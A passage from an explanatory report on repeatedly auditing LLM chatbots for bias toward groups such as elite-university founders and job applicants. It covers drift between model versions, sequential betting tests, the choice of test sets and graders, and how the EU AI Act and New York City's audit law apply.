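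$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{elite}}-\bar x_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The offers had a standard deviation of about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the offers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would receive more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time, rather than the 50% expected with no difference.

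Study 1 measured the shift, mentioned earlier, in the pinned version gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The model's overall pattern across nine effects changed within a year (p = 0.005). Its advantage for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over White American names disappeared.

No single effect passed the strictest test, which treats each of the 36 names as one independent piece of evidence. The simpler test treats each of the 5,400 answers as independent, although each name appears in 150 requests and a model's reaction to one name can influence all 150 answers. Both tests also correct for examining nine effects, since one of nine may look significant by luck. The fall in the elite advantage has a p-value of 0.029 under the simpler test and 0.585 under the strictest. Several shifts can still be convincing together even if none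 is convincing on its own.

Five weeks later, Facchini ran the test again and the elite advantage was 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026. Short-term variation therefore probably does not explain the whole difference over the year. Some other effects, including the advantage for women, changed about as much in those five weeks as they had over the year.

**Study 2** compared four older models with their successors. Founders whom a model declined to fund count as receiving zero.

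| Provider | Elite advantage in euros, old → new | Cohen's d, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

Every successor still favoured elite universities, but whether the bias had grown often depended on the measure. The elite advantage in Mistral's offers fell in euros, but *d* more than doubled because the standard deviation of the offers fell from €106,000 to €39,000 with the new model. In OpenAI's offers, the advantage nearly doubled in euros while *d* fell slightly. An auditor who did not choose the measure in advance could report that bias had either fallen or risen.

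DeepSeek's bias toward elite founders changed form from one model to the next. The older model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two thirds, even though elite founders' overall advantage had more than doubled.

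The overall pattern of effects differed significantly in all four pairs of models. For the elite advantage alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correcting for all the comparisons in Study 2. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day but tested the models in each of the other pairs a year apart, so the differences within those pairs could partly reflect changes in how the providers served their models.

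Study 3 tested whether the elite advantage depended on the language-learning pitch. Six models also judged startups in logistics, bookkeeping, energy monitoring, physiotherapy and second-hand children's clothing. The advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no advantage for the energy startup. The size of the advantage also varied a good deal within each model. Mistral's largest advantage was 2.7 times its smallest, so an audit based on one pitch would have given a poor estimate of the advantage for the others, even on the same day.

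### Does bias persist while the evidence expires?

Facchini concludes that a whole class of models shares the bias and that it persists, while evidence about one model stops being valid when the provider changes that model. The evidence for persistence looks impressive because the advantage for elite founders appeared in all 16 runs with the language-learning pitch, across models from five providers. A likely reason for the advantage is that the models learned from similar texts, which reflect investors' long-standing preference for such founders.

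But Facchini chose this bias partly because it was large and present across models. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two rounds, and fixed only the prediction for Study 3 in advance. The study therefore shows that one widespread bias persisted, but gives little evidence of how many others do. Some do not. The advantage for French names disappeared in the same data, and in hiring tests by Gao, Jiang and Yan, the oldest model favoured White applicants while most newer ones favoured Black applicants.

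*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) found that bias persisted across successive GPT models, but its strength in one model did not predict its strength in the next. The study had 12 models invent 10,000 people each, and measured how closely traits such as gender and ethnicity were linked to occupation, education, social class and interests. A score of 0 means no link, and scores above 1 count as very high. The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. GPT-5 nano, a small model from the same generation as GPT-5, scored only 0.71.

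These differences weaken Facchini's proposal to audit classes of models instead of single ones. A deployer can learn from an audit of a class which biases to look for, but not how strong they are in the model it uses. In DeepSeek's case, such an audit could also have led the deployer to look for the wrong biases.

The claim that evidence expires is better supported, but whether it holds depends on what the audit was meant to establish. GPT-4.1 still favoured elite universities in September 2026, and Facchini could rule out a change in *d* as large as 0.20. The exact size of the advantage was less dependable. If a fund had capped the advantage at €15,000, the model would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026. A small change can therefore make a result near the limit useless, while a result far from it may hold for much longer.

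An audit result that seems to have expired may also have changed by chance. Facchini repeated each run only once, which is not enough to show how much a model normally varies. The elite advantage of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks. But it had also risen from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second half, so the later fall may not reflect any change by OpenAI. The cause of GPT-4.1's shift is also unknown, and there is no record of which model produced the 2025 answers.

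### Re-audits on a calendar and after changes

Some rules set a fixed interval for new audits, such as one year for hiring software in New York City. Facchini would instead tie re-audits to events, such as a model's shutdown notice or a redirect to another model. Applying both approaches to the models in the study shows where each fails. The table assumes the yearly audit takes place every 14 September.

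| Change | Yearly audit | Audit after each announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Google shuts down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June 2026, with notice | Leaves the replacement untested for three and a half months | Tests the replacement before the switch |
| Google redirects gemini-3.7-flash on 8 October 2026 | Leaves the new model untested for 341 days | Tests it at once, if the deployer reads the changelog |
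| GPT-4.1's pattern of bias shifts by September 2026, without notice | Finds the shift, but not its date | Misses it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 favours elite universities more strongly by October 2026, without notice | Finds it 11 months later, if it lasts | Misses it |

Auditing on a fixed schedule requires no help from the provider, but it can leave a deployer relying on an outdated result for almost the whole interval between audits. A model that lasts only eight weeks, as gemini-3.7-flash did, could easily go unaudited under a yearly schedule. More frequent audits shorten the gap but waste effort on models that have not changed.

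Triggered audits respond faster, but only to changes that somebody notices. They can also become too frequent. A product that used OpenAI's chat-latest would have needed three audits in under four months, and a deployer that treated every new system fingerprint as a trigger would have been auditing constantly. A trigger based only on the provider's changes also misses changes in use. A fund that audited its tool on education startups and then began to consider physiotherapy apps would need a new test, even if the model had not changed.

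Brundage and colleagues propose choosing the audit method according to how quickly the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the API's behaviour automatically. Each audit result would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse when one of them changed. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be before a result lapses.

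It makes sense for a deployer to set a maximum age for every result and to retest sooner after an announced change, an alarm from a change detector or a new use. A retest can cover only part of the audit. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even their most limited kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, whereas Facchini's test takes 5,400 short requests per model. If the provider replaces the model, the deployer can usually repeat the testing stage with the same norm. If the deployer starts using the chatbot for a different decision, it has to go back to scoping, because different people may be at risk.

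A new audit result can be compared with an old one only if the deployer has kept the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules. Facchini could rule out the prompts as the cause of GPT-4.1's shift because the files saved in 2025 and 2026 were byte-for-byte identical.

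## How to test for bias repeatedly without false alarms

A test that is reliable when an operator runs it once can become misleading when the operator runs it every day. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a fair system raises a false alarm one time in 20. If a recruitment firm tests its chatbot on new applications every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

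The firm would probably flag a fair chatbot as biased within the month. After investigating a few such alarms and finding nothing, its staff might start to ignore them.

Small daily tests also miss real bias. Suppose the chatbot recommends 50% of male applicants, and its rate for women falls from 50% to 45%. For a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about this many people:

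$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.4975}{0.0025}\approx 1{,}560$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many people. If 50 men and 50 women apply each day, the firm needs a month to collect 1,560 of each. If it tests each day's applicants separately, it will get an alarm on about 8% of days with this gap and 5% of days with no gap, so an alarm is almost no evidence of a gap.

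The firm could instead add each day's applicants to the earlier ones and retest the whole group. This makes real bias easier to detect, but each test is another chance for a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced tests raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, someone who never stops testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

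### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this problem with a sequential test, which an operator can check after every result without raising the false alarm rate. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the chatbot will favour one group. If the chatbot is fair, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, so a very large stake is evidence of bias. After each round, the tester updates the stake *K*:

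$$K_t=K_{t-1}\,[\,1+\lambda_t\,(A_t-B_t)\,]$$

Here $A_t$ is 1 if the chatbot recommends the applicant from group A and 0 otherwise, and $B_t$ is the same for group B. The betting fraction $\lambda_t$ is the share of the stake that the tester risks in that round. It is positive when the tester bets that the chatbot favours group A and negative when the tester bets that it favours group B.

In the following example, each round is a paired test of a man's name against a woman's. The tester always bets half the stake on the man.

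| Round | Who gets a recommendation | Multiply by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the man | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Both | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Only the man | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Only the woman | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Only the man | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | Neither | 1 | 1.69 |
| 7 | Only the man | 1.5 | 2.53 |
| 8 | Only the man | 1.5 | 3.80 |

The tester declares bias when the stake reaches 1/α times its starting value, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the stake must grow to 20 times its starting value. After eight rounds, in which the chatbot has favoured the man five times and the woman once, the stake is only 3.80. If only the man gets a recommendation in five more rounds, the stake will reach 28.8 and the tester will declare bias.

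To see why the false alarm rate stays below 5%, imagine 1,000 people who each start with €1, bet on a fair chatbot and stop as soon as they have €20. The game is fair, so together they will still have €1,000 on average. Nobody can have less than nothing, so on average no more than 50 of them can have reached €20. This is true whenever anyone counts the money. The general result is called Ville's inequality:

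$$P(K_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t)\le\alpha$$

The tester can therefore check the results after every round and stop early or continue longer than planned. The only condition on the bets is that the tester chooses each betting fraction before seeing that round's result.

The fraction of the stake bet each round greatly affects how quickly the test detects bias. Suppose that each round compares a different man and woman, and the chatbot recommends 50% of men and 45% of women. Someone who always bets half the stake on the man will usually lose money, even though the chatbot favours men, because the losses outweigh the slightly more frequent wins. With the best fraction, 0.1, the stake takes about 1,200 rounds on average to reach 20. Testers don't know the best fraction in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts at zero and adjusts the fraction after each result, keeping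 it between −0.5 and 0.5. This usually takes somewhat more data than betting the best fraction from the start.

Paired tests are much faster because both applicants have the same qualifications. If the chatbot treats both applicants alike in 90% of pairs but favours men by five percentage points overall, the best fraction to bet is 0.5, and the test takes about 230 pairs on average to detect the bias.

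Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. When the uncorrected tests detected bias sooner, their false alarm rates were above 50%. The researchers also tried a correction that halves the significance level after each batch of data. With an overall false alarm limit of 5%, the first batch gets a level of 2.5% and the tenth gets only 0.005%, so the test soon becomes very insensitive. The betting test kept false alarms within the chosen limit and almost always detected bias faster than the alternatives at the same false alarm rate.

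Those experiments used conventional prediction models, but the idea also works with language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test. The researchers gave the same prompts to an original model and a copy altered to remove its safety training, scored every answer for toxicity, and had a small neural network place the bets. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered copies of Llama 3, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They did not test for bias between groups, but a tester could replace the toxicity score with a score for stereotypes.

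### Small gaps and inconclusive results

An operator may want to ignore small differences. To allow a gap of up to ε, Chugg and colleagues subtract ε from the difference in each round, so the stake tends to grow only if the gap exceeds ε. The tester runs one game for each direction of bias and raises an alarm if either stake reaches 2/α, which is 40 for α = 0.05.

This tolerance delays detection. In the paired example with a five-point gap, allowing a two-point gap raises the average wait from about 230 pairs to about 770, even with the best betting fraction. The wait becomes very long when the true gap is just above the limit.

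Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured this effect with a different sequential test, one that can clear a system as well as find it biased. After each query, it compares how well the results fit a gap above five points and a gap within that limit. It stops when one explanation fits much better, or reports an inconclusive result after at most 4,000 queries. The researchers tested small models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared results for men and women. The table shows the average number of queries for three of the gaps:

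| True gap | Decisions only | With the model's probabilities | With its raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points in selection rates | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| 9.2 points in selection rates | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| 7.5 points among people who did earn over $50,000 | Mostly inconclusive | Mostly inconclusive | Mostly inconclusive |

More access often reduced the number of queries needed, but not for the gap closest to the limit. The tests that use probabilities or raw scores also measure something slightly different from the decisions people receive.

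For the 7.5-point gap, the test that used only decisions reached the correct conclusion in four of 20 runs and no conclusion in the other 16. A fixed test was right every time, but the comparison is unfair because it included every person in the set that defined the correct answer. More seriously, Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not guarantee an exact error rate. Their test wrongly found bias in two of 20 runs on one model whose gap was under one point. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the error rate, but a regulator who wants a firm limit on false accusations would be better off with a betting test.

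A betting test alone can't clear a chatbot, because a lack of alarm may just mean that there is too little data. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by running two bets at once, one against the claim that the system performs well enough for every sizeable group, and the other against the auditor's claim to have a search method that will find a failing group. The auditor can follow hunches and choose each new case based on earlier results. The researchers sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. But failing to find a problem clears the system only if the search was good enough to find any problem that existed, so an auditor who never tries Spanish prompts can't clear a chatbot's Spanish answers.

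### Choosing the most informative questions

Another way to save queries is to choose the texts whose scores will narrow the estimate most. Hartmann and colleagues do this with a method called BAFA. They start with a large set of texts whose correct answers and relevant groups are known. After collecting some of the chatbot's scores, they train two small models that both roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. They then send the chatbot the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeat until the two gaps are close together.

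The researchers counted how many queries it took to bring the average error below 0.02. BAFA needed 144 queries for a hate speech detector that they had deliberately made biased, compared with 5,956 for a sample balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to occupations, BAFA needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748. The advantage was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable (148 queries compared with 212), and BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries to GPT-4.1-mini.

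These savings matter most when a provider limits the number of requests or charges a lot for each one. For short yes-or-no questions, an extra 1,400 queries may cost less than retraining two models after every batch. BAFA also doesn't reduce the amount of labelling, since it needs the correct answers from the start.

A tester can't put BAFA's results directly into the betting formula, because BAFA deliberately picks unusual cases. Chugg and colleagues' method can correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be chosen, but only if every case had some chance of being chosen. BAFA always picks the cases with the most disagreement, so the others have no chance.

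### A fixed set and a fresh set

The recruitment firm can use these methods routinely. It first prepares a fixed set of, say, 500 applications, with a version of each for every group it wants to compare. Every night it draws 50 of them at random, sends the paired versions to the chatbot and updates the stake. At that rate, the firm would detect the five-point gap from the earlier example in about five nights with no tolerance, or about 15 with a tolerance of two points.

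The nightly draw has to be random, and an application drawn one night must be eligible to be drawn again the next. A chatbot that is fair on average may still favour the man in some applications and the woman in others. A tester who went through the set in the same order every time could learn whom the chatbot favours in each application and use that to win bets, even though the chatbot is fair on average.

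The fixed set makes results comparable over time, but staff may adjust the system prompt until the chatbot does well on those 500 applications. The firm also needs a fresh set, perhaps once a quarter, with new jobs, names and writing styles. Someone who doesn't work on the prompt should write the fresh set and keep it private until the test. If the gap is small on the fixed set and large on the fresh one, probably either the firm has tuned the chatbot to the old test or the new applications have exposed a bias that the old ones missed. Running an earlier version of the chatbot on the fresh set can help show which explanation is right.

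### Many groups and measures

The firm may want to compare eight ethnic groups on both recommendations and suggested salaries. If it runs a separate betting test for each comparison and keeps the alarm threshold at 20, false alarms will become common again. The simplest remedy is to multiply the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, each would need a stake of 200 to raise an alarm. This method is good at detecting a large bias that affects one group but poor at detecting a small bias that affects many.

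Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, compare ways of combining the stakes. The tester can average them, multiply them together, or use a balanced test that takes the mean of the average and the product. In this made-up example with ten stakes, the alarm again sounds at 20:

| Stakes | Average | Product | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 500, nine at 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.0 | 25.7 |
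| All ten at 1.5 | 1.5 | 57.7 | 29.6 |

The average misses weak evidence spread across all ten groups, while the product misses a single strong case because the nine small stakes reduce it. The balanced test raises an alarm in both situations.

The researchers found the same pattern in simulations with 250 streams of data. When very few streams were biased, the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps. When 75% were biased, the product and the balanced test usually raised one within 50 steps. The researchers also tested a medical image model on ten kinds of scan, and the balanced test was nearly as fast as the fastest method whether the model was biased on most kinds of scan or only one.

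Multiplying stakes is safe only if the results are independent. A chatbot's recommendations and salaries for the same applicants are not independent, since one odd answer can affect both. The firm should average those stakes instead, which remains valid when results are related. An alarm from any combined test shows only that there is a problem somewhere, so the firm still has to find out which group is affected.

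### Automated graders

Yes-or-no recommendations are easy to count. If the chatbot also writes feedback to applicants, a grader has to judge whether the feedback is equally helpful, and another language model is often the only affordable option. That model may be biased too. If it gives lower marks to identical feedback when the recipient is called Maria, the stake will grow even if the chatbot is fair.

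*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI study that reran ChatGPT requests under different names, checked its grader against human raters. The grader's ratings agreed closely with people's on harmful gender stereotypes, but less closely on racial ones. It also reported some differences between answers that people did not. An operator could therefore rely more on such a grader for gender than for race, and should have people check a sample of its ratings for every group.

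Some precautions take little effort. The firm can remove names and pronouns before grading and show the two answers in random order. It can also count the pairs that match a stereotype and the pairs that reverse it, then subtract one count from the other, as Eloundou and colleagues do. If the chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John only by chance, it will make the opposite suggestions about as often, so the two counts will roughly cancel out.

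The grader can also change over time, especially if the firm uses it through an alias. The firm should save some old answers and have the grader mark them again every month. If the marks have shifted, the problem is at least partly in the grader.

### Real applicants

Invented applications may differ from what people send, so the firm also needs to check a sample of live decisions. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) is a tool for doing this. The user writes a rule, such as that the selection rates of two groups must not differ by more than a set amount. FairMon recalculates the rates as decisions come in and shows them on a live chart, with a red bar wherever the rule is broken. It can use all past decisions or only those from a recent period, and can pull estimates towards an expected value while there is little data.

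In one demonstration, Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon on Google Play's moderation decisions from December 2025, which Google has to report to a public EU database. Software alone handled over 90% of cases in Italian and English throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, a pattern that no set of invented test cases would have revealed. The researchers suspect Google has too few moderators fluent in some languages, but the reports may also differ between languages in other ways.

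FairMon's alarms use a simple threshold, with no guarantee against false alarms. If a fair chatbot recommends half of all applicants, and the tool compares 50 men with 50 women, the rates will differ by more than ten points about 27% of the time. The firm could use FairMon to spot patterns and a betting test to raise formal alarms. A short time window can also reveal a sudden problem that a betting test might be slow to detect because its stake reflects a long history.

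Some live measures can only be calculated after a long delay. FairMon's other demonstration uses COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its rule depends on whether each prediction was right, which can take up to two years to establish. A recruitment firm would face a similar delay in finding out who did well in the job.

### When nobody knows the applicants' group

Paired tests avoid the problem of missing demographic data because the tester chooses the names. With real applicants, the firm may not know anyone's ethnicity, and US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about it except for mortgages. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes two common substitutes: testers can predict the missing information from related data, or let software find groups that nobody specified in advance.

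Predicting race from names and addresses can seriously distort an audit's result. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) studied 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their own race. They predicted each voter's race from first name, surname and location, and matched the voters to typical car insurance prices for their age, gender and postcode. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% had described themselves as Black.

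Based on the race voters reported for themselves, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black people than for White people. Wrong labels alone would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, because they mix the two groups. But the gap measured with predicted race was $3.42. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in a mostly Black area, and its mistakes were related to local prices. For Hispanic people, the predicted labels made the gap slightly smaller, so no simple correction works for every group.

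The recruitment firm would do better to ask applicants to volunteer their ethnicity, and to store the answers separately from their applications. Those who answer may not be typical, but the firm can at least compare their recommendation rate with that of applicants who don't answer. If the firm has to predict ethnicity instead, it should report the result as uncertain and not base a decision on it alone. It can study some differences directly, such as the language applicants write in.

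### When the applicants change

A gap in live decisions can appear even though the chatbot has not changed. Suppose it recommends 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, regardless of gender. If 75% of women applicants are experienced, it will recommend 50% of women. The firm then advertises at a women's college, and the experienced share falls to 62.5%. The chatbot now recommends 45% of women, which is the 5-point fall the firm was trying to detect.

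A betting test on live selection rates would eventually and correctly raise an alarm, because the rates for men and women differ. But the nightly paired test would show no change, which would suggest that the difference comes from the applicants. The firm can check this by reweighting the women to match the earlier mix of experience. Each experienced woman counts as 1.2 people (75 / 62.5) and each inexperienced one as 0.67 (25 / 37.5), which brings the women's selection rate back to 50%.

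Reweighting explains the gap but doesn't make it acceptable to someone who wants equal outcomes. It can also hide bias if the characteristic used to reweight is itself a product of unfair treatment.

### From alarm to decision

Before the first test, the firm should write down the largest gap it will tolerate, the alarm threshold and the name of the person who will act on an alarm. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to raise the tolerance after seeing the result. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends linking alarms to human review, new audits and escalation.

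The 5% limit on false alarms covers one stake from start to finish. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and it makes sense to begin that audit with a fresh stake. If the tester always bets half the stake, for example, 500 fair pairs like those above will typically shrink it to less than a thousandth of its original size, and it would take a long time to recover if the new model were biased. But 12 restarts in a year could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 46%. To keep the yearly limit at 5%, the firm could raise the threshold for each stake from 20 to 240.

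After an alarm, the firm should run a second test on new pairs, with a sample size fixed in advance. About 420 pairs would give a 90% chance of confirming the five-point gap from the earlier example. A second test at the 5% level would confirm a false alarm only one time in 20. The second test also gives a better estimate of the size of the bias, because a betting test tends to stop just after a run of results in one direction, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

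If the second test confirms the gap, the person in charge must decide whether to restore an earlier version, change the prompt or have people take over the recommendations. If the second test finds no gap, the firm can keep running the chatbot and the nightly tests. When the possible harm is serious, the firm should take precautions before the second result arrives, such as having a person review every rejection. A few days of extra work after a false alarm would burden the firm far less than wrongful rejections would harm the applicants.

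## What laws and standards already require

A baseline standard is a set of practices that every operator must follow, regardless of its size or its product's risk. Riskier products can face stricter rules as well. No existing law requires every chatbot operator to record changes, monitor the system and repeat bias audits. Several rules require some operators to do some of these things, but they differ greatly in how binding they are.

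Binding law carries penalties. For example, New York City can fine an employer that uses hiring software without a bias audit. A certifiable standard is a published list of requirements that an outside body can check before issuing a certificate, but applying is voluntary. Guidance is advice, usually from a public body. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, such as OpenAI's promise to announce every update to ChatGPT's models, and customers can do little if the company breaks it.

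These categories can overlap. A standard becomes binding on a supplier when a customer writes it into their contract, and a court may treat ignoring guidance as evidence of carelessness.

### The EU AI Act and high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam marking among the high-risk uses, which face the strictest requirements short of a ban. A chatbot that answers general questions or drafts emails is not high-risk. Since August 2026, its maker has had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, but the Act does not require the maker to record changes to the chatbot or test it for bias.

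The same model can still end up in a high-risk system. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, but a recruitment firm that builds a screening chatbot on Claude is the provider of that chatbot and has most of the duties for it.

The firm must write technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date, including relevant changes over the system's life. This is close to a change record, but authorities see it only on request and job applicants do not see it at all. The chatbot must also log events automatically, and the firm must keep the logs for at least six months. Comparing this year's answers with last year's would require keeping the logs longer.

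The rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* requires firms to monitor a system throughout its lifetime by collecting and analysing data on its performance and checking that it still complies with the Act. Because the Act includes requirements on bias, firms have to keep looking for bias after launch. But the Act sets no interval, measure or limit, and requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the risk. A firm could therefore claim to comply whether it ran a paired test every night or reviewed complaints twice a year.

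An employer that buys a finished screening tool has lighter duties. It has to follow the instructions, watch how the tool works and tell the provider about problems. The provider must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities. A confirmed case of discrimination could therefore require a report even if nobody was physically hurt.

### When a change requires a new assessment

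Before launch, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider of a hiring tool can do this itself. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts.

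If the recruitment firm started using its screening chatbot to choose which employees to dismiss, that would be a new purpose. Limiting the length of the chatbot's answers probably would not matter. A quarterly update that the firm had described and tested in its first assessment would not count either.

Changes by a supplier are harder to classify. The definition is not limited to changes the firm makes itself, so Google's redirect of gemini-3.7-flash could have counted for a hiring tool that used the model. That would depend on whether the new model affected compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate for women. The firm would have to test the new model to find out whether it needed a new assessment.

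### A later start for the high-risk rules

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's overview, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

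Firms will also have little time to prepare their monitoring. The European Union dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the hiring rules start.

If a company releases a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same tool. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

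The exemption gives companies a reason to release early and then describe every later change as minor. The exemption may not last long for a tool built on another company's chatbot model, because providers retire models quickly. Replacing the model that makes the recommendations looks like a significant change to the design, but the amended Act does not make this clear. A dated change record would at least let a regulator see what the company had replaced.

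### Permission to use sensitive data

The 2026 amendment also made it easier to look for bias. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendment extended this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI.

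An operator has to show that it could not detect and correct the bias with other data, including invented data. It must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first. A recruitment firm may find it hard to justify using applicants' real ethnicity to test for unequal treatment, since a paired test with invented names can usually do that. It would have a better case for using real ethnicity to compare applicants' selection rates.

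The amendment states that this permission creates no duty to look for bias, either for deployers or for systems that are not high-risk. The operator of an ordinary chatbot may therefore use sensitive data to audit it in exceptional cases, but does not have to audit it at all.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Providers must document each model, keep the documentation current and give part of it to companies that build on the model. Free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

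The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. It includes a standard documentation form with entries for the model's version, release date, size, uses and training. Companies that sign this part of the Code promise to update the form when the information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep old forms for ten years after the model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Parliament points out that signing does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

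The form is the nearest EU equivalent of a change record for the model behind an ordinary chatbot. A provider that retrained a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, would have to revise the form. Users would not see the revision, because the form is for regulators and, in part, for companies that build on the model. The form covers the model but not the product layer, so xAI could have restored Grok's old instructions in July 2025 without having to revise a form.

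Its entry on bias requires the provider to describe how it looked for biases in the training data, but not to report how the finished model treats different groups. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess "systemic" risks. The Code singles out four of these (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and they do not include unequal treatment of job applicants.

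### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest existing requirement to repeat a bias audit. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, states that the employer must ensure the audit took place, even if it bought the tool from someone else.

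An independent auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require audits for age or disability. It also sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can publish the result and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a lawsuit under other laws.

The city's rules leave many decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they do not settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The auditor may also exclude data from particular periods if the published summary discloses this, so an audit could omit the months after a model change, which may be the most informative. A new model also does not trigger a new audit before the year is up.

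New York City's AI hiring law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, so many tools fall outside it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet this test: the employer relies only on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. If a chatbot scores applicants and a manager officially gives the score the same weight as an interview and a reference, the employer needs no audit, even if the manager in practice considers only the score.

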